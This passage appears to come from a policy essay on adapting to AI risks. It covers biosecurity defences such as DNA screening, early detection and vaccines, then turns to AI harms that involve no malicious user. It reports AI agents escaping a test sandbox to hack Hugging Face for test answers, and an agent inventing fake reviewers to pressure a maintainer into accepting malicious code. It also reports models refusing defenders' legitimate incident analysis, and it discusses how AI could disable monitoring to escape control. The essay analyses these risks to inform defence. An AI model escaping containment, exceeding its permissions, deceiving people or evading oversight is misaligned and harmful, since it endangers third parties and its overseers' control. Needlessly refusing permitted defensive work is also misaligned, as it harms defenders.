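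A successful biological attack could also do far more damage than a cyberattack. A criminal who breaks into a company's network mostly harms that company and its customers, but a contagious disease spreads beyond the attacker's targets. In the formula N × p × L, biological attacks have few attempts (N) and probably a low chance of success (p), but the loss (L) could reach millions of lives. Because these attacks are rare, it is also hard to learn from experience, whereas network defenders see attacks every day and find out which ones got through.

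On the other hand, someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and can fail at any of these, whereas someone with GLM-5.3 and enough computing power can attack a browser from a bedroom. Avoidance therefore offers more chances to prevent an attack than it does in software, though it is less useful for finding the laboratory itself. In a reply to Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon notes that biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make other weapons easier to control, and that countries have not managed to agree on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention.

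### How much AI helps a novice

The best evidence on practical skill is a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants received only safety training, and had to work out their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

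The main test was whether participants could complete three tasks that together model making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this could be chance, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored, more of its members succeeded. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.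 They chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main test.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people with AI thought less of the models at the end than in the second week. The models performed much worse than written tests would suggest, since the best ones already outscored experts on those tests.

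The trial doesn't establish how much AI would help a real attacker. It gave everyone a laboratory and materials, so it didn't measure how hard they are to get. Its participants were mostly undergraduates who had eight weeks, and a trained biologist or someone with a year to practise might get more or less help from a model. The trial is also out of date. A newer model may make fewer mistakes with sequences, although that wouldn't necessarily help a novice whose cells keep dying from clumsy handling. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results came out six months later, in February 2026. Open-weight models take about that long to catch up on cyber skills, so a government that waited for a trial of each new model might get the results after the model's abilities had spread.

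Developers' own thresholds give faster but weaker evidence. A biological threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached such a level, and OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies called the step precautionary. Neither decision conflicts with the trial, which began that June. The companies couldn't rule out that their models would give novices serious help, but they hadn't found that the models did. The trial's margins were too wide to rule out such help either.

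The broad biology filters on Fable 5 were commercially costly for Anthropic, so its concern was presumably sincere. But a decision about safeguards reflects both what a model can do and how cautious its developer is, and outsiders can't easily separate the two. A new trial with 2026 models would be much more useful than another threshold, even if it arrived late.

### Screening DNA orders and customers

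Many biologists order DNA from companies that manufacture it from a sequence the customer sends. Before manufacture, the provider's software compares the order with a database of dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use. This screening is the most developed avoidance measure in biology. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, trace concern about DNA orders back to episodes such as one in 2006, when a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting.

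Screening is cheap compared with a pandemic, but it isn't free for the companies that do it. Gammack, who works at a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. A competitor that skips it may win the order. This is why DNA companies have asked for binding rules, which is unusual for an industry. The software need not be a large expense for small providers. *Closing the implementation gap* notes that the non-profit IBBIS offers a free, open-source screening tool. Paying people to follow up the matches probably costs more.

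The United States now has the strictest rules, though they cover only part of the market. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026 that takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every customer, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a DNA sequence), using a screener that NIST has verified. NIST will test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks, so the government no longer has to rely on companies' own claims. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding for up to five years.

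The policy does not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. More importantly, an attacker is unlikely to be using federal money, so the policy protects against him only if the supplier he approaches screens everyone. Many suppliers with federally funded customers may do this, but none has to. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term, which starts in January 2027, with binding rules due within a year. If that schedule holds, rules covering the whole American market would probably arrive in 2028.

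The proposed European rules are broader but further from taking effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins report that adoption is expected in 2027. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive* reported in June that member states had agreed their position on a companion directive but had only begun discussing the regulation that contains the screening duties. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that a committee of the Austrian parliament was still debating the regulation in October, and that Austria's states objected to giving the Commission more powers.

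Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since October 2024. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that the guidance asks providers to verify the customer's identity for every order, have customers update their details every 18 months, and get proof of legal authorisation for some sequences. The guidance is thorough, but providers face no penalty for ignoring it.

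The gaps are larger elsewhere. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* finds that only a few countries have updated their biosecurity laws to mention synthetic DNA. France has added it to its list of regulated materials but hasn't told providers how to screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins are more hopeful about the market. American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and large Chinese providers such as BGI have already signed up to the industry's voluntary screening standard. They estimate that American rules could affect roughly half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell to American customers. But they wrote before the November policy, which covers only grant-holders and so gives those companies a weaker incentive.

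Partial coverage matters because an attacker needs only one provider that doesn't screen. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, wants more than 80% of providers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose that 80% of providers screen and each of those catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. A random provider then has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of stopping the order, but someone who can try five providers without consequences has an 81% chance of getting at least one order through.

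Reporting lowers this risk. If every flagged order leads to a police visit, only the first attempt counts, and the attacker's chance falls back to 28%. Another of Sentinel's goals has a similar purpose: public policies should leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't tell which providers are lax and go to them first.

Screening will also need continual revision. Matching works best when a threat resembles something already in the database, and Gammack expects it to become less reliable as AI helps people design sequences unlike anything in nature. Joshua and colleagues, whose organisation has made screening a priority, say that because of advances in laboratory methods over the past six months, screening gene-length orders is no longer sufficient by itself. They are working on better software and on screening shorter pieces, but they admit that screening could eventually become less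 robust than they had hoped, and that they would then put less effort into it.

In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening, in the open letter that accompanies FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers signed even though they would bear the costs, while the AI companies were asking for rules on another industry and would pay little.

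### Equipment and laboratory services

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence. The 2024 American framework covered the sale of these machines. The new policy also requires each machine to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. New machines can meet this requirement most easily, but laboratories may keep older ones for years, so controls on equipment will probably take effect more slowly than controls on orders. Joshua and colleagues call equipment controls necessary to their plan, yet as far as they know nobody works on them full-time.

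An attacker could also pay someone else to do the skilled work. Sentinel is starting a programme on companies that run experiments for customers, automated laboratories, and suppliers of biological materials. These businesses could check customers much as DNA providers do, and a shared system for reporting suspicious customers would help all of them. Customs controls are currently weaker. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it.

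### Detecting an outbreak early

If avoidance fails, the next task is to detect the attack. Doctors may mistake the first cases of a new disease for flu, and infected people can pass it on before they feel ill. Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, an outbreak detected 12 days earlier is one-eighth the size.

Testing sewage is a cheap way to detect pathogens, because one sample covers thousands of people, whether or not they have seen a doctor. Laboratory tests for particular pathogens miss any others. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can also detect pathogens that nobody expected. It costs more, since most of that material is harmless, and someone has to recognise the rare fragment that comes from a dangerous pathogen.

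Testing for listed pathogens can start fairly quickly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up its national wastewater system in September 2020, about eight months after the first American Covid case. Routine sequencing would take longer, because laboratories need more equipment and analysts, and officials need to learn which signals to trust. If a country samples 500 sites every day and each sample has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will have a false alarm every two days on average. Officials will soon stop reacting unless a second test can confirm or dismiss each one.

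Detection doesn't stop anyone from falling ill by itself. Its value depends on what the country can do with the extra days.

### Masks and cleaner air

Protective equipment and clean air can slow an airborne disease before anyone has identified it, and together they can stop an outbreak that neither would stop alone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each infected person infects three others on average, and that masks cut transmission by half and cleaner air cuts it by 40%, independently of each other. Each infected person would then infect an average of 1.5 others with masks alone, 1.8 with cleaner air alone, and 0.9 with both, so the outbreak would shrink only if both were used.

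| Measures | People infected by each case | New cases in the tenth round, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.9 million |
| Cleaner air | 1.8 | 36,000 |
| Masks | 1.5 | 5,800 |
| Both | 0.9 | 35 |

The table leaves out immunity, which would slow the outbreak in the worst scenario. With both measures, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out. The restriction and the defence in the four-year example overlapped, but measures against contagion can achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects when they push the outbreak below this threshold.

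Masks can be handed out quickly from a stockpile, but making more is slow in a crisis, when every country wants them. In March 2020, American health officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country might need in a severe pandemic. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters are better suited to a stockpile because one can last a worker through an outbreak. If they cost $30 each, equipping 20 million health, food, power and transport workers would cost $600 million, plus storage and replacement filters. A government could probably do this within a year or two of deciding to. Workers would also need respirators that fit and some practice in wearing them.

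Cleaning indoor air is harder because there are so many rooms. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter the air they recirculate, or use ultraviolet light to inactivate germs. Schools could install portable filters within months, and putting one in each of 300,000 classrooms would cost $90 million at an assumed $300 per filter. Rebuilding ventilation systems costs far more. It is cheapest when a building is already due for renovation, so reaching most buildings takes decades. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and ventilation, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in buildings. Like the international standard for DNA screening, it doesn't bind anyone until a government or building owner adopts it. Evidence on how many infections cleaner air prevents in ordinary buildings is limited, so trials should come before the largest spending.

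### Drugs and vaccines

A broad-spectrum antiviral works against many viruses, so doctors could try it against a new one. Toner lists developing such drugs, and a universal flu vaccine, among the possible uses of an adaptation buffer. A new drug typically takes around ten years to develop, and many candidates fail, so the benefit comes from having one before an outbreak starts. Gilead had developed remdesivir before Covid, which let doctors begin trials within weeks of the outbreak, although the drug's effect turned out to be modest.

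Vaccine developers can move faster by reusing most of a method and changing only the part that matches the pathogen. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, almost eleven months later. That speed depended on many years of earlier research on related viruses and on mRNA, the technique behind several of the vaccines. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to cut the time to 100 days. Developers need prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, agreed plans for trials, and factories ready to switch production to meet that goal.

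Defences against biological attacks need years of steady funding, which governments don't always provide. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Even a vaccine developed in 100 days would come too late for people infected in the first three months, so masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection would be needed to limit infections until then.

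### Which defences could be ready in time

A measure passes the lead-time test from earlier if it can be working before the capability spreads. For biology, how long that spread would take is unclear because nobody has measured the open-weight lag for skills that would help make a pathogen. The lag is about half a year if it resembles the one for cyber skills, but it could be several years if the most capable open-weight developers also keep hazardous material out of their training data. The lead times below are rough judgements based on the precedents above.

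| Measure | Lead time | After six months | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by willing DNA providers | Months | Mostly in place | In place, with updates |
| A binding screening law | 2–4 years | Draft | Perhaps in force |
| Portable air filters | Months | In priority buildings | In most of those that want them |
| Wastewater tests for known pathogens | Months | In large cities | National |
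| Routine sequencing for unknown ones | 1–3 years | Pilot sites | Possible |
| Respirators for essential workers | 1–2 years | First deliveries | In place |
| Vaccine within 100 days | Many years | Plans | Some prototypes tested |
| New broad-spectrum drug | About 10 years | Laboratory work | Early trials at best |
| Better ventilation in most buildings | Decades | None | New and renovated buildings |

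In six months, a country could put some screening, filters and sewage testing in place, but almost nothing that would end a pandemic. It could build a respectable first line of defence in three years, but work on defences that take longer still needs to start now.

The American screening rules show how much of the lead time can go on deciding policy. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* dates the first framework to 29 April 2024, and it would have taken effect a year later. In May 2025 a new administration ordered a replacement within 90 days, but its officials took 18 months to produce one. Full enforcement will come almost three and a half years after the first framework, even though screening software existed throughout. If Toner was right that the buffer for novices and known pathogens had begun by April 2025, 30 months of it will have passed before full enforcement.

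### The case for longer restrictions

Slow defences are a reason to keep restrictions for longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would cost $1 trillion and that a restriction lowers its yearly probability from 1% to 0.5%. The restriction is worth $5 billion a year, but only $1 billion a year once defences can prevent 80% of the damage. If the restriction costs scientists and other users $2 billion a year, it should be kept until those defences work and then lifted. That might take months for a software flaw, but could take most of a decade for a pandemic.

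Biological restrictions can also be better targeted than cyber ones. Far fewer people need detailed help with the most dangerous pathogens than need help with code, and most of them work at institutions that can vouch for them. It is therefore more reasonable to filter this knowledge out of a general model's training data and offer vetted scientists a separate version that retains it. Specialised biological design tools could also be limited to vetted users, since the people who use them are easier to identify than chatbot users. A trusted body could vet scientists once and give each a single credential for ordering DNA and logging in to AI tools.

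The main argument against this is that restrictions hinder the people who build the defences, as the refusal rates for biologists showed. An outbreak would make the problem worse. In 2020 thousands of scientists switched to studying Covid within weeks, and many had never worked on coronaviruses. A vetting process that takes two months would delay scientists like these when their work was most urgent. Developers could reduce the problem by approving whole institutions and agreeing on emergency access before an outbreak.

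A restriction that would be useful for a decade may also not last that long. One capable open-weight model trained without filtering could end it, so governments should plan as if the restriction might fail in any given year. This uncertainty is a reason to do the quick measures first, even where a slower one would be more effective.

### Defences that also work against natural outbreaks

Most of these defences would be worth having even if AI had never existed. Sewage tests, respirators, clean air and fast vaccines work against natural viruses and laboratory accidents as well as attacks. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid would cost $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. If a natural pandemic of that size has a 2% chance of starting in any year, the expected loss is $276 billion a year, and measures that prevented only 5% of that loss would save almost $14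 billion a year. An official who believes the February 2026 trial shows that AI barely helps a novice can still accept this calculation.

The case for these defences is stronger because they also help with ordinary illness. Cleaner air in schools should prevent some colds and flu every winter, and sewage tests already help hospitals anticipate seasonal waves. Regular use also keeps the equipment working and the staff in practice, which is hard when a defence sits unused for years until an attack.

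But this argument was just as strong before advanced AI, and governments still let stockpiles run down and cancelled vaccine research soon after the worst pandemic in a century. People rarely notice when they have been spared a pandemic, and a country that pays for early detection protects its neighbours too. AI may add some urgency, especially in defence ministries, which can justify spending on protection against attacks more easily than on protection against flu.

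DNA screening is the exception, because it does nothing against a natural virus. Its value depends entirely on how likely deliberate misuse is and on how many attackers would have to order DNA from a company that screens. It is among the cheapest measures in the table, and its own industry wants governments to require it, so even a fairly small chance of an attack would justify it.

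## AI systems that cause harm without a malicious user

An AI system can cause harm even when nobody intends it, either because the system acts outside its instructions or because an institution relies on it to make decisions and it makes them badly. Bernardi and colleagues apply the same chain of use, initial harm and impact to these cases as to malicious use, but note that there may be no user.

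The threat of prison may deter a fraudster but not a program, so avoidance has to rely on legal pressure on the organisation that runs the system. Defenders may also have less time to prepare. An adaptation buffer exists because most attackers have to wait for a capability to spread, but a misbehaving system may be one that its developer has never released. Outsiders can then encounter its abilities before any defender has had access to them.

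### Decisions handed over to AI

The 2024 paper's third threat model is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Company boards, ministries and armies have a reason to use an AI system that seems quicker or better than a committee, and institutions that hold back may fall behind. As AI does more of the work, people find its output and records harder to check, so they start relying on AI auditors as well. The initial harm occurs when AI makes high-stakes decisions alone on a large scale and nobody can oversee them. The impact could be a series of bad decisions, or a population that has lost the skill to decide for itself. If the systems' goals are incompatible with people's, the loss of control could be permanent.

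As an avoidance measure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in certain high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new medicines. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a drug stays the same after approval, while developers replace their models every few months. By the end of a two-year trial, the tested version would be obsolete. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that AI may seem better than people on average and still sometimes make much worse decisions. Such a system would pass a trial that measured only average performance, so trials would also have to include rare situations, such as a false missile alarm.

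The most familiar defence is human review, where a person has to approve what the system proposes. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer, weakens this defence. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in 27 radiologists reading mammograms. They told the readers that an AI system had suggested a rating for each image, but they had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. This was a small experiment in one profession, but it is a bad sign for reviewers with less training and less time per case.

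Human review of an AI system's decisions can increase the number of errors. Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 wrong. If reviewers catch 20% of those errors but also overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they fix 40 errors and create 98, leaving 258 wrong decisions. If they instead catch 80%, 138 remain. An agency could estimate how many errors its reviewers catch by slipping known errors into their work.

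Reviewers would probably do better if they reached their own view before seeing the system's recommendation. But that takes as long as deciding without the system, which removes most of the reason for using it, so the practice makes sense only for rare and serious decisions. One example from Bernardi and colleagues is a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself. Requiring a human decision there adds almost no work in ordinary times, whereas a bank can't have a person judge each of millions of card payments.

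For routine decisions, auditing a sample is more practical than checking every case. If an AI system decided 10,000 claims and got 200 wrong, a random sample of 500 would contain about ten errors. That is enough to notice if the system has become much worse, but about 190 other people would still have a wrong decision. Bernardi and colleagues want auditors to check high-stakes decisions before anyone acts on them, and want other people to test the auditors by trying to fool them. An AI auditor is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Two independent systems that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%, but two copies of one system might still miss 10%.

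Whistleblower protection depends on people being close enough to see what is going on. A caseworker can report that her office approves every AI recommendation without reading it, but once the office has no caseworkers, nobody is left to report it.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, much as antitrust authorities undo corporate decisions that hurt consumers. But if a benefits office dismissed its staff two years ago, switching off its AI system would also stop the payments. To avoid this, the office would need to keep some staff practiced in the work and occasionally run without the system for a day, and somebody would have to fund that before anything went wrong.

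"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" also lists research into making AI systems do what people want even when people can't supervise them. This fits awkwardly under adaptation, which by the paper's definition leaves the AI as it is.

These measures are also hard to time, because a gradual handover has no clear warning to start a buffer and no date by which the defences must be ready. Each step may look sensible, and officials may never reach a point where they feel they have to act.

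### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The evidence is much better for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because several of them went beyond their instructions in 2026. In July, OpenAI tested its models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so keeping it from the public would not have protected Hugging Face.

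The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an AI research institute, counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

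| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, then rebuilds the affected system |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and resume their messages |
| 9 July | The attack begins |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
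| 13 July | Last recorded action in the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI learned of its role in the attack a week after the attack had ended, and almost eight weeks after one of its teams had seen the first signs. The people who handled the July outage didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant. The programmer Simon Willison, who pieced together a timeline from a video about the incident, writes that OpenAI found out when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been, because someone had used them in the attack.

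Hugging Face therefore had to defend itself without help from OpenAI, the company that knew most about the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses AI to separate real threats from routine security data. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its first public statement about the incident that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun containment before the two companies spoke.

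Safeguards on other companies' models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. Using AI to analyse the record of the attack meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model less than a month old, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident, but doesn't conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access to its cyber models only afterwards. Vetting likely victims in advance would have been more useful.

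The defences limited the damage better than they kept the agents out. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They got in on a Saturday, and Hugging Face disclosed the following Thursday that it had detected them "earlier this week", so they probably had access for more than a day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

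*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. This is reassuring about the outcome but is weaker evidence about the defences, because the agents had no use for anything else. Forlini reports that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a simulation-only mode. Agents with the same access and a destructive goal could have done far more harm in the same weekend.

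Other outsiders had less chance to respond. The agents used an application as a base that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and Hugging Face could not have secured it. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services. On 28 July, 15 days after the attack ended, OpenAI was still notifying service owners. A small company without a security team like Hugging Face's might never have known about the intrusion unless OpenAI told it.

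Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the American law against computer hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988. A crime could be difficult to prove because the law is largely about people who intend to enter a system without permission, and it isn't clear that anyone intended to here. Making developers pay for the damage would avoid the question of intent. It would also give them a reason to act on signs like those OpenAI's team saw in May.

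### The maintainer who refused the code

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July, within a week of OpenAI's disclosure. In ten of the 122 runs of its hacking exercise, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the remaining five models in the exercise took none.

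In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several people, one of whom vouched for the code as an independent reviewer, and pressured a maintainer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that another user of the site flagged the code as malicious. The agent denied this, claimed to have corrected an innocent mistake and substituted a new malicious version, but the maintainer still refused to accept it.

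Human review worked much better here than with the mammograms, probably because the maintainer had no reason to trust a stranger's code, could reject it without losing anything, and had been warned by someone who had checked independently. A radiologist who expects the machine to be right has none of these advantages. But this is only one case. Many maintainers are already overloaded with AI-generated reports, and a tired one might have believed the fake reviewer.

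AISI learned of the problem when its security monitoring flagged an unusual connection, and it ended the tests within about an hour of the alert. But The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the most serious case lasted 34.5 hours. For much of that time, the project relied for protection on whoever happened to read the code. AISI now plans to monitor its tests in real time.

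Scientific American reports that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated. However, Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. These conditions were unusual, so the 8% rate is not a good estimate for ordinary sessions. Anthropic found far fewer cases when it reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In three incidents, Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration and entered the systems of real organisations. That is about one in 47,000 runs, but most of the other runs presumably had no internet access, so the rate is weak evidence of how models behave when they have it.

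The models in those incidents reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only the newest, a research prototype, stopped by itself, and Anthropic says even that model went further than it should have. Newer models may be getting better at stopping, but Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI test is a reason not to count on that improvement.

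### Why Toner leaves AI takeover out

Toner says her argument for adaptation does not cover the risk of AI systems taking control. People have a lot of experience with technologies that give bad actors more power, and have usually adapted over time. They have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would help.

Bernardi and colleagues' cycle of adaptation assumes that somebody can still respond after a failure. Britain, for example, learned to make roads safer from decades of crashes, each of which left the rest of the country intact. A system that could outwit its overseers might use its first success to stop them from trying again to control it, by disabling their monitoring or copying itself to places they can't reach.

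The July incident gives this argument some support, although those agents were only trying to pass a test. They found unknown flaws in several systems, and hardening works only against flaws that defenders know about or can contain. Axios reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring. A more capable system trying to stay hidden could start with those credentials. OpenAI was also slow to learn how to contain its agents. Its rebuild in early July was a second attempt, and the agents were back on the internet the day it was finished.

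The first AI systems to escape control could be dangerous but will probably still have limits. They will need computers, accounts, money or people's cooperation, and ordinary defences can deny them some of these. Dividing a network slows an intruder whether or not a person is directing the intrusion. DNA screening doesn't depend on who placed the order, and offline backups help a hospital recover from any attacker that couldn't reach them. Hugging Face and the maintainer both stopped agents with defences meant for human attackers.

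Failed attempts may also warn people before a stronger system arrives. OpenAI itself called the July incident a "warning shot". How much this helps depends on the number of attempts that come too early to do lasting damage (k), the chance that somebody notices each one (d), and the chance that people then understand it and respond adequately (r). If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one adequate response is

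1 − (1 − dr)^k.

Suppose AI systems make five early attempts to cause harm, and each has a 50% chance of being noticed. If people respond adequately to 80% of the attempts they notice, the chance of at least one adequate response is 92%. If they respond adequately to only 10%, it falls to 23%. If a sudden jump in abilities means there is only one early attempt, the figures are 40% and 5%. An adequate response to one warning may still not be enough for the next system, and systems that hide their failures would make attempts harder to notice when noticing them matters most.

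OpenAI's weak point was getting warning signs to the people who could act on them. Somebody saw the agents misbehaving in May, but the information didn't reach those people. A developer can improve this with little effort by deciding beforehand whom to tell about such a sign and what work to stop until they understand it. After July, OpenAI improved its monitoring and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. Such a delay may be the most important response to a system that outside defences might not contain, and nobody at Hugging Face could have ordered it.

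## How much restriction should remain

Nearly everyone in this debate wants both restriction and adaptation. They disagree mainly about how long to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and how far governments should go to do it.

### The case for stopping the spread

Restriction makes most sense against a weapon that anyone could build and nobody could defend against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A real nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but suppose it had taken only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists couldn't have kept the method secret for long, because others would have worked it out, and a ban on glass would have left plenty of old panes. If one person in a million were willing to use such a bomb no matter what happened to them, there would be about 8,000 such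 people.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global cooperation become far stronger. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

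Persuasion hardly helps against this kind of weapon. Nobody knows how many users it would take to devastate civilisation. If each range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely, changing the minds of half of the 8,000 reduces the risk by only about 8%. Bostrom estimates that halving the number would reduce it by 5 to 10%. Protection against every such weapon would therefore require governments to watch everyone in real time. In his most extreme illustration, people wear cameras and microphones around their necks and software analyses the recordings. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known. Against particular dangers he suggests milder measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

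Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply a more moderate version of this reasoning to AI. They would let a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. In their view, biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure favour the attacker, because a cure takes far longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and many power and water systems run old software that their operators can't easily update.

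They would have governments license sales of advanced AI chips, track every resale, and require the chips to disable themselves in countries where they aren't allowed. Developers would protect their models' weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against the most capable states, because that much security would drive away too many foreign researchers. Public models would have safeguards, with exceptions for verified users such as virologists. They also suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

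Toner reads this as a plan to indefinitely prevent such models from spreading. But Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner adds that many other supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something limited, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. She suspects they talk about terrorists because AI takeover, which worries them at least as much, sounds less respectable.

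### The case for relying on defences

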